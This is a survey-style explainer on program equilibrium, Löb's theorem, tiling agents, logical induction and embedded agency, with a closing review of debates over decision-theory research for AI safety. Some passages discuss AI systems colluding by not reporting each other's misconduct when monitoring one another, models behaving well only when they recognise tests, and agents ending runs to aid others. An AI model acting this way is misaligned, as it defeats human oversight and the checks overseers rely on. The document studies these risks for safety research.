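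By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can also prove P, even though the system is supposed to prove only truths. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true," it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. This makes it hard for an agent to justify trust in its own proofs.

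The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's methods allow such self-reference.

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it also proves "L is provable". Together with L, this gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
3. That is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives P.

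### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot will cooperate in the same way, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
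4. Peano arithmetic can establish step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate, because each finds a proof that the other will. The argument still works if they are written in different programming languages, or even if they use somewhat different axioms.

The result depends on what each program does when it finds a proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program called CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Although CUPOD sounds friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default, two CUPODs that can search through long enough proofs defect against each other. The proof is the argument above with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

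Critch and colleagues left open what happens when CUPOD meets a FairBot with the same search limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one specific proof system, in which swapping the words for the two actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so it must be the one that defects. FairBot scores 5, and CUPOD, the more cooperative program, scores 0.

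### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 paper, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

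The second condition needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. Showing that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector requires showing that FairBot finds no proof of cooperation. Because an inconsistent system proves everything, this amounts to showing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for this check.

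Barasz and colleagues use the example of a cold virus to defend exploiting unconditional cooperators. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost never does, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting other people. This is reasonable for a virus, but PrudentBot would exploit a trusting person in the same way.

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot earns 1 against TrollBot, and the unconditional cooperator earns 3. More generally, if two programs of the type they study ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot responds only to behaviour, so Yudkowsky and Soares could not easily dismiss it as unfair.

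### Searches that have to stop

FairBot as described may search forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and used it to show that two FairBots that only consider proofs of up to k characters cooperate if k is large enough. Nobody has calculated how large k must be for a particular pair of programs, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this calculation among the field's open problems. The size of k matters because a program that tried every text of 1,000 characters, with 100 possible characters, would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to check. A practical program would need a much better search method.

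For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs would do instead of running them, and they check the results in Lean, the proof language used in the vericoding benchmark. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months.

Limited searches cause further trouble for programs like PrudentBot, which rely on another program's search failing. A proof that no proof of up to k characters exists may itself be longer than k characters. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to limited searches with the right settings. Duclaux and colleagues found pairs of programs whose outcome depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs.

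### Running the opponent instead

A program could avoid proofs by running its opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with randomness. With a small probability ε, the paper's program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another, and every program above it copies that. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average.

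An unconditional defector earns 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates at random and 1 otherwise, which averages

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

If ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. With ε = 0.05, the payoff is 1.2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose an opponent defects with a small probability δ. It gains 2 when it defects against a cooperator, or 2δ on average. But the simulation also shows a defection with probability δ, and Oesterheld's program acts on the simulation with probability 1 − ε. The opponent then usually gets 0 instead of 3, so it loses about 3(1 − ε)δ. Defecting occasionally pays if

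2δ > 3(1 − ε)δ, or ε > 1/3

The limit on ε rises with the frequency of defection, from 1/3 when defection is very rare to the 1/2 found above when it is constant. So if ε is at most 1/3, no opponent can earn more than 3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The program has a major practical advantage over FairBot because it can handle a neural network even if nobody can prove anything about that network, but a program that always defects can exploit it with probability ε.

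*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, considers players who submit different cooperative programs. Suppose one submits FairBot and the other submits the simulating program. A proof that the simulating program always cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulating program would then cooperate whether it acted at random or copied FairBot's move. By Löb's theorem again, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

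### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare code can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure if the others did their worst, which is 1 in this Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether programs that simulate each other can sustain the same outcomes.

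Oesterheld's original program fails with three players because it would have to simulate two opponents. With ε = 0.05, each simulation would start an average of 1.9 more, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues therefore give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program reads from the list how many imaginary rounds have already taken place, simulates everyone in those rounds, and then acts as it would in a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the guaranteed minimum. If the programs store results instead of repeating simulations, the expected running time is finite.

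With only private random numbers, the programs cannot sustain all of these outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. The first can defect and take 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he defects three-quarters of the time, and each of the others hires a lawyer whenever a simulation shows him defecting. Their simulations use different random numbers, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, whether or not he is actually defecting. He averages 10.75 pieces, and even the harshest response leaves him with about 10.66, so cooperation breaks down. Running more simulations would not help, because he can base his choice on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations one opponent runs.

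### Bargaining between programs

Because program games have many equilibria, the players may disagree about which one to aim for. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates two-thirds of the time with anyone who always cooperates, and defects against everyone else. An opponent who always cooperates gets 2 on average, more than the 1 from mutual defection, while the program's owner gets about 3.67. If both players submit such demanding programs, they may both end up with 1.

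Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to reduce the harm from such clashes without settling who should win. For example, two companies might use programs to divide $100. Each program can insist on $60 or be flexible. If only one insists, its company gets $60 and the other gets $40. If neither insists, each company gets $50. If both insist, the companies go to court and lose $20 each.

The companies could agree in advance that an arbitrator will give each of them $30 if both programs insist, and instruct the programs to bargain as if each company would still lose $20 in that case. The programs then make the same choices as before, but each company is $50 better off whenever both insist. If that would have happened 10% of the time, each company gains $5 on average, though neither needs to know the percentage to see that the change is worthwhile. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto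 improvement, meaning a change that makes nobody worse off however the programs would have played.

The instruction is essential because programs that knew a clash was worth $30 would probably clash more often. By insisting against an insistent opponent, they would lose only $10 compared with giving in, instead of $60. Each company would also be tempted to tell its own program the truth, but readable code would let the other company check whether it had. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that people can verify only afterwards.

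*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds a similar safeguard into the programs. The programs first work out what their default versions would do, and if that would be wasteful for both, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. The companies could still disagree about which better outcome to choose, since one might want $40 for itself and $20 for the other.

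### Language models as programmers

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. The researchers first collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. This shows that models can follow strategic code, though not that they can predict a program that is also trying to predict them.

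The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write Python programs to play against each other. The programs could read each other's code and played ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent could then study its opponent's last program and write a new one, for ten programs in all. The researchers ran every pairing ten times. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

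The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated populations in which more successful types became more common, both honest and deceptive populations were stable. In the Coin Game, where agents move around a board, those that simply maximised their payoff took over.

This is weak evidence for program equilibrium, because players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game by reacting to past moves. The agents increasingly did this as they settled on variants of tit for tat, and their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less later. A one-shot game would be a better test because it has no past moves to react to.

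*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently used language models to interpret policies written as code, and improved the policies through written feedback. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations, but used eight fixed programs in a one-shot game. When the programs could read each other's code, every population in the main simulation ended up fully cooperative, although universal defection was also an equilibrium.

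### Would real AI systems be transparent?

Barasz and colleagues wrote that their theorems show that a better approach to decision-making is possible, but not that it is practical. They considered the assumption of perfectly reliable source code exchange especially artificial. A company is unlikely to give a competitor its model's weights, and even if it did, the competitor would need to know that those were the weights in use.

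Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs know less about each other. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a model without seeing its code can run into the same problem, since a model that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently elsewhere. In their experiments with partial transparency, cooperation generally increased with transparency, with some exceptions when transparency was low.

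Cooperation between AI systems can be bad for people. Suppose two AI systems monitor each other, and each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would be better off if neither reported. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means keeping quiet, and FairBot's theorem describes how the monitoring could fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this kind of collusion in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* because some alignment proposals depend on AI systems checking one another.

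Duclaux and colleagues point to the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. They present this as a puzzle about cooperation, but shared training could explain it without any agent reading another's code. They suggest that developers should control how much AI systems can learn about each other. That would be difficult with copies of the same model, because each copy can learn a lot about the others by considering what it would do itself.

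## Agents that reason about themselves and trust their successors

FairBot reads another program's code to decide whether to cooperate with it. An AI that can rewrite itself has a harder decision, because it must judge whether its successor will reason well. A safety property will survive a long series of rewrites only if each version passes it on and has grounds to trust the next. Researchers call this tiling, because the pattern repeats from one version to the next, like tiles on a floor.

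Suppose a program controls a dam and opens a gate only when it has a proof that the town downstream will stay dry. It could replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule, but it cannot check the new version's decisions in advance, because they will depend on rain that has not fallen and on calculations the old version is too slow to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

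### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found that agents that act only on proofs have trouble meeting this requirement. Before it hands over the dam, the old version has to prove the general statement that if the new version's system proves that opening the gate is safe, then opening it is safe. If both versions use the same system, then by Löb's theorem a system that proved this statement would also prove that opening the gate is safe, even in weather that makes it unsafe. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove the statement, and the old version can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

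*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegating is harder than acting. An agent needs only one correct judgement to take an action, but to delegate it must vouch for every judgement its successor might make, and it cannot vouch even for its own current reasoning.

An agent can vouch for a weaker system. Take three:

- T₀ is Peano arithmetic.
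- T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true.
- T₂ is T₁ plus axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true.

An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, because T₂ has exactly the extra axioms the approval needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent has no such axioms, so it can only approve a successor that uses something weaker than Peano arithmetic. An agent that started with T₁₀₀ could rewrite itself a hundred times before reaching T₀. Each successor can prove less than the agent that approved it, although people usually expect self-improvement to make an AI more capable.

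The descent is sometimes avoidable. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Designers could also forbid the AI to rewrite certain parts of its code, such as the part that checks proofs. People, rather than the agent, would then vouch for the proof system, as they do for the small checker in Guaranteed Safe AI. This seems reasonable for an AI that controls a dam, but it is less attractive for one that is supposed to improve its own methods of reasoning without limit.

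James Payor suggests another approach in a small result on tiling. The agent proves that there will be proofs of safety in the future, rather than that the future will be safe. The dam program can do this for one step by reading its successor's code and checking that the successor opens a gate only after finding a proof. Someone must still infer "the town will stay dry" from "there will be a proof that the town stays dry". The program cannot do so because of Löb's theorem, but its designers can if they trust the proof system.

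The obstacle also affects theories unrelated to rewriting code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics assume that an agent knows every theorem, knows what follows from what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions imply Löb's theorem, and the logics become inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this, though a consistent logic does not by itself give an agent a reason to trust a successor.

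A broader objection is that proof is the wrong tool. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any proof about the environment rests on assumed probabilities, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, and that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. The objection is right about physical surroundings such as rain and rivers. But an agent that calculates probabilities also needs a reason to believe its successor will calculate them well, and ordinary probability theory helps little with this because it assumes a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

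### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) removes that assumption. It introduces a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as new proofs appear.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that if an agent's probabilities break them, a bookmaker can offer bets that the agent will accept and is certain to lose money on. The argument is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. That condition is hard to state in mathematics, because one person may have worked out far more consequences of the same axioms than another. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that the agent should not lose money without limit to any bookmaker who uses a reasonably fast method.

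*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its current price is the probability the agent currently assigns to the claim. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

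Suppose the claims are that the tenth digit of pi is a 7, that the hundredth is, and so on through the powers of ten, and the market keeps pricing each at $0.30. If about one in ten is true, a trader who sells a share in each collects $0.30 and pays out $0.10 per share on average. After 1,000 claims the trader is about $200 ahead, and the profits keep growing. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move towards $0.10, unless some fast method can predict the digits better. Similarly, if a claim and its negation both stayed at $0.40, a trader could buy both for $0.80 and be sure of receiving $1, so the two prices must add up to $1 in the long run.

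Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that supplies the proofs. An ordinary program can calculate its prices on any given day, though the known construction is far too slow to use. The prices are guaranteed to be good only in the limit. The criterion permits any finite number of bad prices, and no theorem establishes the day on which they become good.

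The self-trust theorem is the result in *Logical Induction* that matters most for successors. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above p, its current probability under that supposition is at least about p. For example, suppose it gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5 today and expects to have thought about it much more by next year. If it supposes that next year's probability will be above 0.9, it already gives the conjecture a probability of about 0.9 or more under that supposition. It does not need to know what it will discover, so this meets the Vingean principle.

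Löb's theorem does not rule this out because the trust is only approximate. If the price of the sentence "tomorrow's price for this sentence will be below $0.50" were clearly below $0.50, the sentence would be true and the price too low. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and the price too high. A logical inductor's price for such sentences settles so close to $0.50 that a trader without perfect precision cannot tell which side it is on. The self-trust theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one. It also holds only in the limit and covers only the later beliefs of the same process. An AI would need a different argument to justify switching to a new design or to determine whether its successor will keep its goals.

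### Three tiling theorems

Abram Demski is trying to extend this kind of trust from beliefs to actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. This trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The two agents can be the same AI at different times, or a person and an AI. One way to state the aim of alignment is to build an AI that people trust in this sense. If the AI also trusts people in this sense, it does not want to interfere when they try to shut it down.

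Causal decision theory fails the test, since an agent that follows it would pay to bind itself before Newcomb's predictor examines it. Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, and prove their first theorem for agents that choose a whole policy at once. They assume fairness, meaning that results depend only on how an agent behaves. Suppose one robot solders its circuits so that it will always refuse blackmail, while another only pretends to solder them and refuses anyway. Under fairness, both get the same results. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is therefore an equally good one that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

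The proof is correct but not very informative, because an agent that makes all its decisions in a single calculation has no later decisions to trust, and no real agent could do that calculation.

So Demski and colleagues turn to an agent that makes each choice separately, still using its original probabilities. Such an agent can have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first press but tells it when it is making the second. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it will press red the other time with probability 0.8, its options at the first press are worth:

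- pressing red: 0.8 × 5 = $4
- pressing green: 0.2 × 10 = $2
- pressing green and rewiring itself to press green again: $10

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered alone. With that assumption and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues say they are dissatisfied with this result, because the agent's trust in itself follows directly from assuming that its decisions are well coordinated.

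In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. It knows that it will follow the same rule later, but not what it will do, and from this it concludes that forcing a particular later action would gain nothing. The theorem relies on five assumptions, two of which are especially strong.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that a self-modification changes the agent's response to a single observation and cannot trigger further modifications. Retraining a neural network changes its response to almost everything, so the theorem does not yet cover the kind of self-modification that AI developers are most likely to see. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this assumption considerably but not remove all limits, because an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea.

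The other concerns how well the agent can judge choices it has not yet made. Suppose a careful calculation would show that the best move in a chess position wins 60% of the time. The agent does not have to know the move in advance, but it has to expect at least a 60% chance of winning before it has done the calculation. Demski and colleagues call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal online note, is an attempt to weaken this requirement. According to the note, if the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, the same proof shows that it never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. This would be useful if ε shrank to zero for all available modifications at once as the agent learned, but nobody has shown that it does.

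The three theorems hold exactly, not just in the limit, but they assume an agent that already has all the expectations it needs, and they give no method for computing them. They also don't show whether the agent's goals are good. Under the same assumptions, an agent with a faulty reward function would be just as willing to leave itself unchanged.

### Combining trust with limited computation

Demski's plan for a more realistic theorem is to give an updateless agent the beliefs of a logical inductor. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so the agent would commit to plans it made before it had done any reasoning.

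A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests what the agent should do instead. This time the predictor asks for $10 on heads and rewards a willing payer with $100 on tails. The coin is biased to an unknown degree, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Paying is worthwhile if

100 × (1 − h) > 10 × h, or h < 10/11

where h is the chance of heads. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate h. If he averages over everything the agent might have seen, the tosses are irrelevant and it should treat the coin as fair. So an updateless agent already takes account of evidence whenever the predictor does. Demski and colleagues would like it to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, and to ignore what it has worked out only when it has a good reason to.

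Nobody has a precise version of this yet. The theory needs something to serve as an observation, and when an agent just thinks for longer, the only full record of what has changed is a list of all its beliefs. A sentence containing that list is much longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra conditions that give such long sentences sensible probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these and a few other conditions will be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem, "if still woefully unrealistic".

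Work in 2026 has concentrated on what an updateless agent may learn. A strictly updateless agent in some senses does not learn, so *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page that Demski revised in May, describes agents that change some of their probabilities without updating fully on the evidence. Demski also wants to cover agents whose concepts change. He considers this important for trust between people and AI, because the two may not describe the world in the same terms. He has written that he has many ideas for the next tiling theorem but has found it difficult to choose an achievable step.

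### Players who predict each other

An agent can at least study its successor's program. Predicting other agents is harder because they are also predicting it. If two agents simulate each other, the simulation may never end, and if each considers only strategies simpler than its own, each fails to consider the other's strategy.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update by Bayes' rule will learn to predict one another in a repeated game, provided each gives positive probability, a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. It is difficult to find a set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that set. This is another form of the realizability problem, in which an agent's hypotheses fail to include the other reasoners in its world.

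Small sets of strategies can work. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose every strategy has the form "cooperate until round t, then defect, and defect forever once anyone has defected". A player who is fairly sure that the other will defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, which is another strategy of the same form. But players who could consider only these strategies would be helpless in any other game, and several theorems seemed to show that no rich set could work.

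Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano supplied the missing tool in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 'heads' with a probability above 0.5?" It must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly 0.5. These programs may also consult the oracle.

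One could try to break the oracle with a program that asks whether its own output is more likely to be heads than tails, then does the opposite. A definite yes would make the program output tails and a definite no would make it output heads, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes at random half the time. The program then outputs heads with a probability of exactly 0.5, in which case the oracle may answer either way. By asking whether a program's probability of outputting heads is above 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, another program can find that probability to within a thousandth in ten questions, without simulating the first program.

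Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this device to solve the problem in general. Their set consists of all the strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. It includes every computable strategy, and it also includes the best responses of players with beliefs about the whole set. They prove two main results about what such players do:

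- If the players know the game, repeat it for ever and see each other's moves, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.
- If they do not know the game, or even that there are other players, the probability that each is playing close to a best response still approaches 1. For this result the players must explore, by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

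In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the present round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, without being told to randomise.

The earlier impossibility theorems remain true, but their conditions do not hold here. One requires that for every random strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that always makes a move the random strategy might have made, and some oracle strategies have no such deterministic counterpart. Another assumes that a small random real number is added to each payoff. Players randomise in matching pennies only when heads and tails look exactly equally good, and adding arbitrary real numbers would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues allow only games that programs can describe, and in those games the oracle can keep the ties exact.

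Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are the exploring strategies built on them. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, but with no way to tell how close the current guess is. For example, a program can guess whether another program will run for ever by answering "for ever" and changing the answer if the other program stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up right, but while the other program is still running, nobody knows whether the current answer is final. Convergence to equilibrium is a second limiting process, and the theorems do not give the number of rounds it takes.

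The result proves that consistent mutual prediction is possible, but it doesn't give real systems a way to achieve it. Wyeth and colleagues point out that all players must share the same oracle, which is hard to justify. They suggest that this might be a fair model of people with a common culture, or of parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for one agent that predicts its own later actions, and they use it to fill a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its next action instead of planning it. An equilibrium may also be a bad outcome, such as permanent defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

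### Agents that include themselves in their world model

Players in that theory learn about each other, but they treat their own choice as independent of everybody else's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents form hypotheses about the whole universe, including themselves, and predict their own actions along with their observations. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

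Suppose an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, against an AI that may be a copy of itself. If it expects the other to make the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when

3r > 5 − 4r, or r > 5/7

so the agent cooperates if it expects a match more than about 71% of the time. This is evidential decision theory, and it does not require the players to read each other's code, as FairBot does.

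Meulemans and colleagues argue that a general preference for simple explanations already favours such similarity. Suppose one agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Adding an unrelated agent of the same size to the universe takes another 1,000 bits, while adding a copy of the first takes only a few. Under AIXI's prior, every extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so the universe with the copy starts out vastly more probable than one with any particular unrelated agent of that size. The researchers prove that with a prior of this kind, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

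Their convergence theorem assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the real universe is among an agent's hypotheses. The agent's predictions then approach the truth, even when the other agents keep learning and changing. The agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth for all computable universes at once, so no ordinary program could exactly implement their ideal agent.

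The word "subjective" matters because an agent that has always defected has no record of what its copies do when it cooperates. It could keep believing that they would defect anyway, and nothing it observed would correct that belief, much as the agent that always took $1 never learned that the $100 was harmless.

Meulemans and colleagues consider their agents a good theoretical model of current AI agents, which are also built on networks that predict actions and observations together. The comparison is loose, because developers normally use the predictive network only as a starting point for reinforcement learning and do not have the agent plan with its predictions. It still suggests an experiment that needs no oracle. Researchers could have language models play a single round, tell them that their opponent is a copy, a different model or a person, and vary how reliable that description is.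 If the models reason as the theory predicts, they should cooperate more as the stated chance that the opponent will make the same choice increases, with the change coming at around 71% for these payoffs.

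## How researchers and funders have rated these programmes

The theorems about successors and copies describe agents that nobody can build yet. Safety researchers disagree about whether such results will ever matter for real systems, and the longest public argument has been about decision theory.

### Why study decision theory at all?

In 2018 Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that it worked on decision theory because causal and evidential decision theory both give strange advice in some cases, which suggested that people had misunderstood something basic about good decisions. MIRI did not aim to install a particular decision theory in an AI, and it did not mind if good reasoning arose in a system without anyone programming it. Bensinger thought that developing AGI without understanding counterfactuals would be like building a system to reason about uncertainty without knowing probability theory.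 The builders might succeed by trial and error, as evolution did, but they could not predict which designs were promising or find the root cause when one failed.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, gave more modest reasons for studying decision theory in 2019. He hoped to learn about the nature of rationality, identify ways a flawed decision procedure could make an AI fail, and make progress on puzzles such as free will. He did not expect people to solve decision theory for good, since any theory they chose might have a flaw that other agents could exploit. He preferred to find out how an AI could discover and repair such flaws itself, just as someone who has to factor a large number is better off looking for an algorithm than starting to divide.

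Rohin Shah, who now works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, doubted in 2018 that any of this work would help with the first powerful systems. He argued that updateless decision theory and logical induction explain little about AlphaGo, and that ordinary machine learning explains it better. He was less sure that the work wouldn't help with later systems, but he was unsure whether a single ideal form of reasoning exists. If it does, researchers would still have to find it, understand it and apply it to machine learning before somebody built powerful AI another way.

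Shah also argued that the research is urgent only if developers can build powerful AI without this theory and the result is a catastrophe that the theory would have prevented. If nobody can build powerful AI without it, neglecting it now does little harm. He found it plausible that systems far more capable than people would need such a theory, but expected direct work on machine learning to be enough for the first powerful systems.

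Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, replied that AlphaZero's designers did rely on older theory, including probability and game theory. He thought the question was whether the new work could become equally influential. Shah agreed that such influence would prove him wrong, but said he would be surprised to see it if powerful AI arrived soon. The history supports Filan's general point, but probability theory had developed for centuries before anyone used it to build a Go program.

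Leopold Aschenbrenner put the objection more bluntly in 2023, writing that nobody could solve alignment without working on actual machine-learning systems. One reply was that the early theorists wanted new algorithms that would be easier to align, and had never planned to apply decision theory to deep learning. This answers the charge that they were confused, but it makes the research depend more on developers' willingness to change their methods.

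### Could a capable AI settle these questions later?

Shah suggested using direct methods to make the first powerful systems safe enough, then using those systems to help solve the theoretical problems before anyone built much stronger ones. Others have argued that a self-modifying AI could repair its own decision theory, and that preventing AI from seizing power is more urgent than protecting it from exotic threats by other AIs.

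Dai accepts that people will have to leave some philosophy to AI. He objects that this requires an AI that does philosophy well, and nobody knows how to specify or check that. People also could not simply test an AI for decision-theoretic flaws, because they have no formal definition of one. An AI that is good at most tasks could still have such a flaw, since it may appear only when an adversary triggers it.

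Abram Demski has described a trap that two capable agents might be unable to leave. Suppose each suspects the other of following a strategy of cooperating 1% of the time with anyone who also follows it and always defecting against everyone else. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, two agents that follow this strategy earn about 1.03 each on average, and an agent that abandons it alone earns at most 1, although each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

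Intelligence does not obviously solve this problem, because each agent is already responding correctly to what it expects of the other. Postponing decision theory is therefore easier to justify for questions that an AI can settle by itself than for questions about what several AIs will come to expect of one another. Developers may also need some answers to the second kind of question early, since they already use AI systems to check other AI systems.

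### What language models do in Newcomb-like problems

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models would take one box in variations of Newcomb's problem. They were worried that an evidential reasoner supervising a copy of itself might keep quiet about a flaw in the copy's plan, because its own silence would be evidence that other copies will keep quiet about its flaws. Both models tended to take one box.

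Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors later released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) write in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Oesterheld's group was the first to find that more capable models lean towards evidential decision theory, and that Anthropic saw the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

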